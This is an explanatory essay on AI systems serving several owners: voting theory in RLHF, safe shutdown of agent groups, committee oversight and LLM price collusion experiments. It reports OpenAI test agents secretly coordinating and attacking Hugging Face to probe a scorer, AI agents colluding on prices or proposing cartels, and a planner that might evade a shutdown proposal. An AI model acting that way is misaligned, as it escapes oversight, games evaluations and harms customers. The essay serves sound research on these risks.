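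Under these conditions, the principal can set up a contest whose equilibrium is at least as good for her as any arrangement with the single agent. In a simplified example, one agent has six answers and submits its favorite, which is worth 4 to the principal. If two agents with the same tastes split those six answers instead, one still submits that favorite, and the other submits an answer that may be worth 7 or 2. The principal takes the better of the two, so she gets at least 4.

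"At least as good" is weaker than the provable improvement claimed in the paper's abstract. The assumptions also exclude some of the cases that would worry a principal most. If one misaligned agent has far better answers than the rest, it can submit poor answers that the principal has to accept, and her expected benefit can fall almost to zero.

In experiments with small models, ALIGN scored slightly higher than the best alternative method. It scored 34.8% against 33.0% on a set of competition problems, 64.3% against 62.8% on grade-school problems, and 24.6% against 24.1% on a version of the grade-school problems with larger numbers. The assumption about correlation held only on average. For one agent, the correlation with the principal was positive on just 66% of the grade-school problems. Because the researchers chose the formula for the agents' interests, the experiments don't show how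 the contest would work with agents that have hidden goals.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Critch and Krueger worry both about machines that coordinate badly and about machines that coordinate unexpectedly well. In July 2026, agents belonging to one developer, OpenAI, coordinated in a way that nobody had planned. OpenAI was running about 1,200 of them, supposedly isolated from one another, in a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that they seemed to be attacking mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

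The incident shows that 1,200 supposedly separate systems can turn out to be a large cooperating group. Oversight is also hard at this scale, since a person who spent one minute on each message or file would need nearly 1,170 hours to review them all. The incident is weak evidence of how often agents organize themselves in ordinary use, because these agents were taking a hacking test.

Critch and Krueger argued that even discouraging findings about relationships between AI systems would be useful. If such relationships proved too complex to arrange safely, researchers could advise the world to build at most one very powerful system, or none if making one system serve many people also proved too difficult.

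### Stopping a group

The attack took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A developer must identify the agents before it can stop them, and even after identifying them, it will find a group harder to stop safely than a single machine.

Stopping every machine at once may be dangerous even if stopping one is safe, as with the baker's five vans. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hospital, where one doctor can take a sick day but they can't all take one at once. Suppose the hospital has ten doctors and needs six. Each doctor can correctly reason that nine will remain if she stays home, but if all ten reason this way on the same morning, the patients have no doctor. Testing each machine's shutdown separately would miss the problem, because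 every test would succeed.

Shutdown can also go wrong when a few machines keep running, because their safety may have depended on the machines that stopped. Taking off is normally safe for a pilot, for example, but it would be extremely dangerous if air traffic controllers around the world were on strike. In a large group, some machines are likely to keep running after a stop command. If each of 100 machines independently stops 99% of the time, all 100 stop only 37% of the time.

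Precautions against one of these dangers can make the other worse. Stopping the machines a few at a time gives people or backup systems time to take over, but it also lengthens the period in which some machines run without the rest. The order also matters. For example, planes should stop taking off before the controllers leave. A safe procedure therefore has to account for which machines depend on which.

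Critch and Krueger found partial precedents in patents for shutting down faulty or intermediate parts of a computer network without disrupting the rest, but these methods seem to rely on parts that follow rules fixed in advance. Machines that have learned to work together may depend on one another in ways nobody has written down.

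## Many people and one system

The baker's vans all serve one set of wishes, no matter how many she runs. When she shares a fleet and its planner with the pharmacist and the grocer, the system no longer has a single goal to learn. Somebody has to choose a rule for combining three sets of wishes into one decision, and no rule has every property the owners might reasonably ask for.

### Three owners and a circular vote

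Suppose one van is free before eight. It can go to the school, the hospital or the market, and the owners rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | School | Hospital | Market |
| Pharmacist | Hospital | Market | School |
| Grocer | Market | School | Hospital |

The baker and the grocer prefer the school to the hospital. The baker and the pharmacist prefer the hospital to the market. The pharmacist and the grocer prefer the market to the school. Each owner's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Wherever the system sends the van, two of the three owners would prefer the same alternative.

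Voting in stages doesn't help, because whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. If the owners first choose between the school and the hospital, and then between the winner and the market, the van goes to the market. If they start with the hospital and the market, it ends up at the school. If they start with the market and the school, it ends up at the hospital.

The owners can also gain by voting dishonestly. When the first vote is between the school and the hospital, honest voting sends the van to the market, which is the baker's last choice. If she votes for the hospital in the first round, it beats the school and then the market, and she gets her second choice.

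### What the voting theorems rule out

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Its best-known result is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, about rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Arrow asked for four things:

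- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking covers every pair of options and contains no circles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. One person's preference between any two options then always becomes the group's.

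This leaves many rules for people who will give up one of the conditions, usually the fourth, but sensible rules can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. The Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which breaks the circle by ignoring the narrowest majority, elects B. All three methods use the same ballots, so whoever picks the method affects which option wins.

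Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a second theorem in the 1970s, about dishonest voting. It covers any rule that picks one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator, then in some situation a voter does better by misstating her preferences. The theorem does not show that such situations are common, or that voters will know enough to exploit them.

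It also assumes that people may have any preferences. Suppose three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to her own. Their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the final score is the average, the first person can lower it from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If it is the median, the middle rating, it stays at 6 whatever she reports. The shop owners can't use the median because their circular preferences don't fit on a single scale.

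They could instead draw a name at random each morning and have the system obey that owner. Nobody would then have a reason to lie, but the van might go somewhere that helps one owner slightly and harms the other two a great deal.

### Adding up what people want

Rankings leave out how much each owner cares. Suppose the system also knows each option's utility to each owner, meaning a number for how much the owner values it:

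| | School | Hospital | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Pharmacist | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Grocer | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 13 |

The system could send the van to the hospital, which has the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi gave a general argument for adding utilities this way. If the principals agree about how likely each outcome is, his theorem implies that a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that stay fixed.

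The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and the weights can change the outcome. Doubling the baker's weight sends the van to the school, and doubling the grocer's sends it to the market. Observing the owners' choices doesn't determine the weights either, because a baker with utilities of 20, 12 and 0 would make exactly the same choices as one with 10, 6 and 0 but would have twice the influence on the total.

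Adding is also only one way to combine utilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Adding the utilities gives a tie, but multiplying them favors the first answer, since for two people 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. To choose between adding and multiplying, someone has to decide whether equality should count.

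*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that a fixed weighted sum is no longer the best deal when principals disagree about facts. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice, who is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob, who is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan even though neither cares about the color. In general, a Pareto-optimal policy multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability, under that principal's beliefs, of what the system has since observed. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become nine to one in Alice's favor. Over time, weight moves toward whoever predicted the observations better.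 The policy is Pareto-optimal only by the principals' own expectations at the start, and it assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Bob may want to leave the arrangement once he has lost the bet. In the town, a grocer who misjudged the river would get fewer deliveries afterward, even though the shop would need them as much as before.

### Why people might mislead a shared system

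*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2020) extends the assistance game to several people, who no longer share one reward with the machine. The machine tries to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards, but each person cares only about her own, so she may gain by misleading it.

Suppose the system watches the baker and the pharmacist run the fleet for a day each and then copies the average of what they did. The baker wants 60% of the early trips to carry bread, and the pharmacist used 20% of them for bread on his day. If the baker demonstrates her real preference, the system will use 40% of the early trips for bread. If she instead uses every early trip for bread, the average rises to the 60% she wants.

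*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues in December 2020, showed that working out the best lie is feasible in realistic cases. For a widely used family of learning methods, a program can quickly compute the most useful misleading demonstration. The paper also cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters trained it to make racist comments. They knew that they were training it, and they faced no penalty for sending extreme messages.

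Their remedy is to learn from work whose results matter to the person doing it. Suppose three people each pick one of three jobs, and the machine then does the most popular one, breaking ties at random. One person values the jobs at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people have picked her second and third choices. If she picks honestly, there is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she picks her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she does better by lying when she is only voting. If she must also do the job she picks and gets its value herself, she gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 by being honest and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by lying. For this voting rule, the share of possible preferences that could make lying worthwhile falls from one third to one ninth.

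To remove the incentive entirely, the least a person can lose by giving a dishonest demonstration has to exceed the most anyone could gain by misleading the machine. If a person could gain up to 10 by misleading it, and loses only 1 by doing her second-best job, her own work must count for more than ten times as much as the machine's. This condition is hard to meet because people usually automate work to do less of it. As the machine does more work relative to the people it learns from, they have less reason to be honest.

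Honesty isn't enough either if the machine learns only what each person likes best. Two owners might slightly prefer a route that would ruin the third, and watching them choose it repeatedly would not reveal the problem. The July paper therefore proposes shared control, in which the machine hands control to one person at a time and generally carries out her choice only if she hasn't chosen it before. She then has to reveal her second choice, her third, and so on. The machine learns each person's complete ranking but not how much each person cares, so it can limit how far the result falls short of the best one but can't guarantee the best.

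### Raters as voters

Developers of AI assistants face the same problem on a larger scale. In RLHF, they use raters' choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The usual method treats disagreement between raters as random error around one correct judgment. Conitzer and colleagues object that people often disagree because their values differ. When they do, training combines their preferences by a rule that nobody deliberately chose. The researchers argue that developers should decide openly whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it.

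They sketch two ways to do this. A developer could have a jury rank the same set of answers and combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training. Alternatively, the developer could train a model to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, apply that model to a representative sample of the people the system affects, and combine the predicted ratings. The second method can represent people who never rated anything, but it will misrepresent them if the predictions are wrong.

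Later research, surveyed by Halpern and colleagues, found that standard training ranks answers by the Borda count if it has unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Under the Borda count, an answer scores well if people would usually prefer it to another answer picked at random. This favors answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable, which may be good compromises or merely bland, over answers that some people love and others hate.

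The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies, and language models produce many of them. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Then add a slightly clumsier copy of B that every rater likes a little less than B. Answer A beats both versions of B 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. Answer B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats its copy, so it averages 70%. The reward model now ranks B above A, although no rater has changed their preference between them. One repair is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbors, but a developer then has to specify what counts as close.

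Real reward models also have to score answers they have never seen, so they can't set each score separately. As a result, a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for a simple kind of reward model, and later work extends it to richer kinds. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

Asking each rater for only one comparison is another limit. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may form two camps with strong opposing views. Under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell these cases apart.

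Some newer methods don't force disagreements into a single ranking. One computes a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the options that no other option or mixture of options would beat on average. For the early van, the school, the hospital and the market each get a one-in-three chance. An option that beats every other by a majority gets the full probability. When raters reliably notice small differences, maximal lotteries have the best worst-case guarantee of any method that uses one comparison per rater. Standard training risks a shortfall at least about twice as large. A lottery makes more sense for contested questions of value than for arithmetic, where a wrong answer shouldn't get a chance of being chosen because a minority of raters prefer it.

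In 2025, Halpern, Micha and two of their coauthors proposed training several reward models that together reproduce the split among raters. A developer could use these models to show several answers or to let users choose between them. Personalization goes further by fitting the system to each user. This moves back toward single/single delegation, but it could also reinforce what people already believe. Conitzer and colleagues consider giving different groups separate systems, but warn that those systems might conflict.

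### Private meetings and predictable committees

The people who share a system also have to oversee it. Suppose the pharmacist suspects that the planner is misleading the owners, and he wants to propose shutting it down. He might keep quiet because the planner could learn of the proposal and make itself harder to stop before the others agreed. Critch and Krueger included committee privacy among their research directions because of this worry.

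Secure rooms and encryption are the obvious first defenses. Because designers also build the system that might eavesdrop, they could train it to behave the same way whether or not it learns what the committee said. Critch and Krueger suggest doing this by adapting methods that keep statistical programs from discriminating on the basis of particular information. But if the system never acts on leaks, its behavior gives no sign that they are happening. If the safeguard later failed, the system would have a store of private information to act on.

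A system may serve a committee better if it understands how the committee deliberates. Instructions leave gaps, and Critch and Krueger suggest that a system could fill them by working out what the members would have decided in a much longer meeting. It would need to know how much authority each member has and how their opinions change as they talk. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the aim of understanding the committee this way is opposite in spirit to privacy, and that the same knowledge could help a system manipulate the committee. They leave this conflict for further research.

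Keeping the meetings secret would not solve the problem. A system that can predict how the owners will settle a question about Sunday deliveries might also predict that the pharmacist will propose a shutdown after two late insulin deliveries. Designers could forbid the system to make predictions about its own shutdown, but they would then have to check that it doesn't make them.

### How many people it should take to stop a system

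Critch and Krueger suggest that some systems should stop only if all their overseers agree, while others should stop if any one overseer gives the order. Suppose each of a system's five overseers detects a real fault with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1 when there is no fault.

If the five overseers judge independently and any one of them can stop the system, it keeps running through a fault only when all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. When there is no fault, all five stay silent 59% of the time, so the chance of a false alarm is 41%. The table also shows a case where their judgments are correlated: half the time they judge independently, and the other half they all repeat the reading of one shared instrument, which has the same error rates as a single overseer.

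| Votes needed to stop | Faults caught, independent | False alarms, independent | Faults caught, correlated | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 41% | 90.0% | 25.5% |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 0.9% | 87.1% | 5.4% |
| All five | 32.8% | 0.001% | 56.4% | 5.0% |

When overseers judge independently, the best voting rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, even though a majority looks like a good compromise. Suppose there is a fault on 10 days out of 1,000. Compared with majority voting, letting any one overseer stop the system prevents about 0.6 missed faults over that period and causes about 400 more unnecessary stops. That is worthwhile only if a missed fault is at least roughly 690 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, which is unlikely for a bakery's vans but easy to believe if the fault could kill everyone.

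Correlation makes the three rules more alike. If the overseers always repeated the same reading, every rule would catch 80% of faults and give 10% false alarms, and five overseers would be no better than one. In the table, correlation raises the false alarm rate under unanimity from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20. Overseers' judgments can become correlated when they use the same monitoring software, defer to the same colleague, or receive the same misleading report from the system. Discussion before a vote may also make their judgments more correlated, although it lets them share evidence.

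The calculation assumes that the overseers agree about what a fault is. If the baker could stop the planner on her own, she might do it because the pharmacist was getting more of the early vans, or threaten to unless she got more herself. Critch and Krueger warn that stakeholders could abuse such a power, or stop a system so often that it isn't worth sharing. That would defeat one purpose of shared control, which is to give competing developers less reason to race.

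### Two employers and one driver

In economics, multi/single delegation corresponds to common agency, in which several principals separately try to influence one agent. *Common Agency* (1986), by B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, analyzes this problem. The problem is the reverse of Holmström's team problem, in which one arrangement had to motivate several workers.

Suppose one driver carries parcels for the baker and the pharmacist. If he takes care, he always arrives on time, and if he doesn't, he arrives on time half the time. Arriving on time is worth 20 to each employer, so his care is worth 10 to each. He takes care only if his bonuses for punctuality add up to at least 12. If each employer offers 6, each gains 4. But offering nothing is also an equilibrium, because an employer who paid all 12 would lose 2. Bernheim and Whinston showed more generally that principals who set incentives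 separately may not bring about the action they would have chosen together.

Even when an AI system follows instructions without needing a bonus, its principals can work against one another. For instance, if they mark every parcel urgent, the label no longer shows which parcels are urgent.

### How deployed models rank their principals

AI companies reduce this kind of contest by deciding in advance whose instructions take priority. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide that links to the version of 18 December 2025, lists the levels from highest to lowest as root, system, developer and user. A "developer"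 here is someone who builds a product on OpenAI's model, not OpenAI itself.

Developers and users can't override rules at the root and system levels. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, whatever the developer has written. Many other policies are defaults, which rank below the user's instructions. For example, the model should normally avoid abusive language, but it should generally comply when a user asks to be roasted. An earlier version had the same basic order, with the platform's rules first, then the developer's instructions and then the user's, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*.

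Anthropic calls a business that builds on its Claude models an "operator". The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators and then to users. The order isn't strict, because users keep some protections that operators can't remove.

These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, but a model may not always comply. The rankings avoid circular votes by letting one party prevail, much as Arrow's theorem allows. This is easier to accept when the top party insists on only a few rules and leaves most decisions to others. But a ranking settles conflicts only between levels. If the baker, the pharmacist and the grocer share a planner built on one of these models, all three are users, and the company that built the planner still has to decide whose parcels go first.

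## Many people and many systems

A company that builds one shared planner can decide whose instructions come first, because every instruction passes through that planner, but it can't do this for a system that someone else owns. If a baker's system and a pharmacist's system both send a van to a hospital's only loading bay, neither system has to follow the other owner's instructions, and there is no ranking of the owners to determine whose van goes first.

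*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes three ways this differs from having one principal behind all the agents. One is that there is no single decision-maker. When two of the baker's own vans met in a narrow lane, she could tell both to keep left, but for the loading bay, the two owners need an agreement, a rule they accepted beforehand, or an arbiter they both recognize.

Trust is also limited. The baker's five vans had no reason to deceive one another, but the pharmacist's system might gain by reporting that a box of shampoo is insulin. Even honest systems may follow different safety rules or accept different levels of risk.

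The remaining difference is that audits have to cross organizational boundaries. The baker can read all the logs when two of her own vans collide, but when one of them collides with the pharmacist's van, half the logs belong to him. Each owner needs a way to check independently who did what and what information each system had at the time.

MPAC is a protocol, a shared format for messages between agents. Its main rule is that agents should announce changes before making them. A coordinator program compares the plans and reports any overlap. If the parties don't settle a conflict in time, the coordinator blocks further changes to whatever they are disputing.

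In one demonstration, an agent working for a programmer called Alice planned to fix a security bug, and her colleague Bob's agent planned to remove duplicated code. Their plans overlapped in two files, and each agent separately proposed that the security fix go first. The dispute was easy to settle because Bob lost little by waiting, both agents ran on the same company's models, and the two programmers were on one team, so a manager could have decided for them. In another test, three agents finished a code review in 27 seconds instead of 132, but this was a single run, and the agents in the slower version had to take turns.

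Qian and colleagues also assume that the coordinator behaves well, which brings back part of the trust problem. If the pharmacist runs the coordinator, the baker has to trust the pharmacist. A protocol can also show two owners that their plans conflict, but it doesn't give them a reason to compromise.

### Two shops set their prices

Suppose the baker and the grocer sell the same bread, and each has an AI system that sets a high or a low price every morning. The table shows what each owner earns and what the customers gain.

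| Baker's price | Grocer's price | Baker | Grocer | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| High | Low | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Low | High | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Low | Low | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

If both systems are perfectly faithful, each tries only to maximize its own owner's earnings. When the grocer's price is high, the baker earns 4 by pricing low and 3 by pricing high. When it is low, she earns 2 by pricing low and 1 by pricing high. Her system therefore prices low in either case, and so does the grocer's. Both owners earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both prices had stayed high.

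Both systems have understood their owners. The baker couldn't do better by changing her own system's instruction, because pricing high alone would earn her only 1. Making each system more obedient, or better at working out what its owner wants, wouldn't change the outcome.

So far this resembles the traffic jam on the High Street, but here the prices also affect the customers who buy the bread. When both prices go from high to low, the owners together lose 2 and the customers gain 4, so the total rises from 6 to 8. The owners' failure to cooperate is ordinary competition from the town's point of view.

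The test of Pareto-optimality doesn't settle which view is right. If only the owners count, two low prices fail the test, because both owners would prefer two high ones. If the customers count too, all four outcomes pass, because any change from one to another hurts somebody. Low prices give the highest total benefit, but that matters only to someone willing to add the owners' profits to the customers' savings. Designers who try to make AI systems cooperate with one another therefore have to ask whom the cooperation would harm.

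### When the shops compete every day

The argument for low prices assumed that the shops compete only once. If they compete every morning, each system can price high until either one undercuts the other, and then price low forever.

Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, stand for how much a system values tomorrow's earnings compared with today's. Keeping the price high earns 3 every day, which is worth a total of 3/(1 − δ). Undercutting earns 4 today and 2 on every later day, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. If the rival takes an extra day to notice, the undercutter earns 4 on each of the first two days, and δ has to be at least about 0.71 for keeping the price high to be as good.

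Two faithful and patient systems can therefore keep prices high without communicating. But pricing low every day is also an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium real systems will reach, so finding out requires experiments.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated two firms competing for 300 rounds, with a separate GPT-4 agent setting each firm's price. The agents saw both firms' past prices and their own firm's sales and profit. They kept written notes from round to round but couldn't send each other messages. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with nothing about cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars.

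The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. In one prompt they repeated that profit came first, and in the other they mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level (the equilibrium of a single round). With the first prompt, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist who owned both firms would. A small difference in wording, which a shop owner might consider unimportant, changed how much customers paid.

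Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers reset runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than with its original notes. Fear of retaliation, or at least text expressing it, therefore explains part of why prices stayed high. Asking the model beforehand is a poor safeguard. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

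The sellers in these runs were mostly alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when sellers differ, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximize profit over a long period and "myopic" agents to maximize it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
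| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one myopic agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and data fit the calculation above, in which an impatient seller undercuts and a rival who is slow to notice makes undercutting more tempting. A difference in model size didn't help customers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers kept prices even higher than two, but adding more sellers eventually did help customers.

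Instructions about patience don't always work, though. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only slightly, from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents also wrote about price wars more often. One possible reason is that the instruction still drew their attention to the future.

How a firm uses a model also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. In such a market, most older learning algorithms end up pricing near cost. Language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of rival prices and chose a new price every round, but moved toward competitive prices when they saw only a summary and revised their plans every 25 rounds. An inspector who examined only the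 model and its prompt could therefore miss what determines the price.

Agents can also divide up customers instead of matching prices, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where competing firms sold several products. Agents that can send messages may propose a cartel. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run simulated vending businesses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

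All of these markets were simulated. Keppo and colleagues point out that there is little public data on real pricing by language models because firms have only recently started using them for it, so nobody yet knows how much the models raise prices in real shops.

### Bargaining through an adviser, a coach or a delegate

Cooperation looks better when everyone it affects takes part. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in 81 groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides, but good trades were hard to find because nobody knew the others' values. On each of a game's nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined.

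Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A delegate made the move for the player, who couldn't veto it. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could decline the help on any turn.

In an earlier study with the same game, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, while the coach added about 3 and the adviser less than 1. Yet 44% of the players said they would choose the adviser for another game, while only 19% would choose the delegate, 15% the coach, and 21% no AI.

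Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to what people did with good suggestions. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only about 30% of players revised an offer after hearing from the coach. But some of the difference may come from the set-up. The model took more than 10 of the 60 seconds in a turn, which left people less time to consider advice but didn't hinder a delegate.

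The evidence for the delegate is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers call the group gain significant there, and its uncorrected p-value is 0.033, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. But they tested three kinds of help, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to work by chance. After they correct for this, the p-value is 0.10, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

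In games where the delegate was available, players who never used it to make offers still gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier study. This might mean that other people's agents had improved the offers being made, which would matter a great deal for affected parties. But the difference is not significant after correction either, and players chose whether to use the delegate, so those who declined it may simply have been better bargainers.

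### Paying someone else's agent

In the examples so far, each agent has served one owner. *Games Played Through Agents* (2003), by Andrea Prat and Aldo Rustichini, is the closest counterpart in economics to multi/multi delegation. It models several principals and several agents, and every principal can offer every agent a payment that depends on what that agent does.

Suppose human managers set the bread prices and will take money from anyone. If both prices are high, the baker would earn 1 more by undercutting the grocer, so she is willing to pay her manager up to 1 to do it. The grocer would lose 2, so he is willing to pay 1 to her manager to keep her price high. If each owner pays the other's manager 1 to keep the price high, neither owner can gain by outbidding the other. Each owner is then left with 3 − 1 = 2, the same as if both prices were low, while each manager gains 1 and the customers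 gain nothing.

Here the payments at least produce the largest total for the owners and managers together. Prat and Rustichini showed that this can fail, in a way that never happens with only one principal or only one agent. For example, suppose two drivers are free at seven o'clock. The pharmacist needs one of them, which is worth 4 to him. A florist needs both, which is worth 3 to her. The most valuable arrangement gives the pharmacist a driver, but no set of offers is stable:

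- If the pharmacist hires one driver for less than 3, the florist can outbid him and get the other driver for almost nothing.
- The florist won't pay more than 3 for the pair, so she pays one of them at most 1.50, and the pharmacist can outbid her for that driver.
- The florist can't use a single driver, so she withdraws. The pharmacist then cuts his offer, and the bidding starts again.

Even if an AI system has no use for money, the company that supplies it might accept payment for adjusting its behavior. The baker would then need to know who else was paying the company that supplies the agent that sets her prices.

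### Looking inside someone else's system

One of the four research directions Critch and Krueger propose for multi/multi delegation concerns when outsiders should be able to inspect a system. The baker wants to know whether the pharmacist's vans will brake for hers, but an inspection could also expose his customers' addresses. If she can inspect his system only a few times, she has to choose her questions carefully.

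The research direction itself is about AI developers. Critch and Krueger want criteria for how much computing power, data or communication capacity a group would need to build prepotent AI. A government could use these criteria to decide which developers have to register and accept audits. Some American farming regulations similarly apply only to farms above a certain level of production or fuel storage.

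To find the threshold safely, Critch and Krueger suggest starting with games, measuring how much extra speed and memory help a system win, and working toward a theory that can predict which system would dominate a contest before anyone runs it. Building many powerful systems to see which ones get out of control would be unsafe. If a threshold were published, developers might buy slightly less computing power than would trigger an audit, much as drivers tend to travel close to the speed limit. A list of what it takes to build a dangerous system would also help anyone who wanted to build one.

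### Unwritten rules and private changes

Inspection helps only if people know what behavior to expect, and much of what they expect of one another isn't written down. Critch and Krueger imagine a buyer, Alice, who offers to overpay Bob's company with her employer's money. Bob's company would profit, and he may never have read the relevant law, but he might still refuse because he doesn't want to help Alice betray her employer. A second research direction, social contract learning, aims to have AI systems learn such constraints.

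Self-driving cars are an early test of this kind of delegation. When two of them meet, the interaction involves at least four parties, the two cars and their two passengers. Each car has to protect its own passenger well enough that the manufacturer keeps its customers, while also accommodating the other car. Large numbers of cars also have to avoid collectively causing traffic jams.

In the bread market, this could go wrong if a system that learned norms by watching shopkeepers learned never to start a price war. Some sellers do follow this norm, but customers pay higher prices because of it and never agreed to it. The system couldn't learn from sales records what arrangement between sellers customers would have accepted, because those records only cover what customers bought.

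A third direction deals with owners who change their systems after others have come to rely on them. Suppose the baker and the pharmacist agree to spread their vans over the morning, but one of them then secretly edits his system to rush. He delivers more parcels on time than before, and she delivers fewer. Critch and Krueger use the term "reimplementation security" for ways to prevent modifications that would make the interaction unsafe. Developers could scramble a program's code so that people can run it but not easily understand or alter it. They could also let engineers test changes without reading all of the code, and authorities could monitor who has the hardware to reverse-engineer a powerful system.

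These protections would also hinder honest repairs. Critch and Krueger warn that a powerful system could even use them to stop people from correcting its code. Scrambled code also makes comprehension harder, so the baker would have to rely on a system whose workings she couldn't read.

### An equilibrium with a person in it

The fourth direction concerns whether people will keep a place in these interactions. In an example from Critch and Krueger, a business owner writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire companies that specialize in search rankings, so she hires one to design her layout. When she falls behind again, she lets the company choose her headlines, and eventually it writes everything. Each step makes sense given what her competitors are doing, but she ends up with no role as a writer.

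Machines might replace people in a similar way because people are slower or make worse decisions. People also can't show others the contents of their minds, whereas a program can provide a record of its internal processes. In dealings that require trust, a machine could replace a person for that reason alone.

Critch and Krueger analyze the problem using program equilibrium, an idea from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player, after seeing the other's program, would gain by submitting a different one.

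This can change the result even if the shops compete only once. Suppose both owners submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, price high. Otherwise, price low." Both programs price high, and each owner earns 3. If the baker submits anything else, the grocer's program prices low, and the baker earns at most 2. Neither owner gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium.

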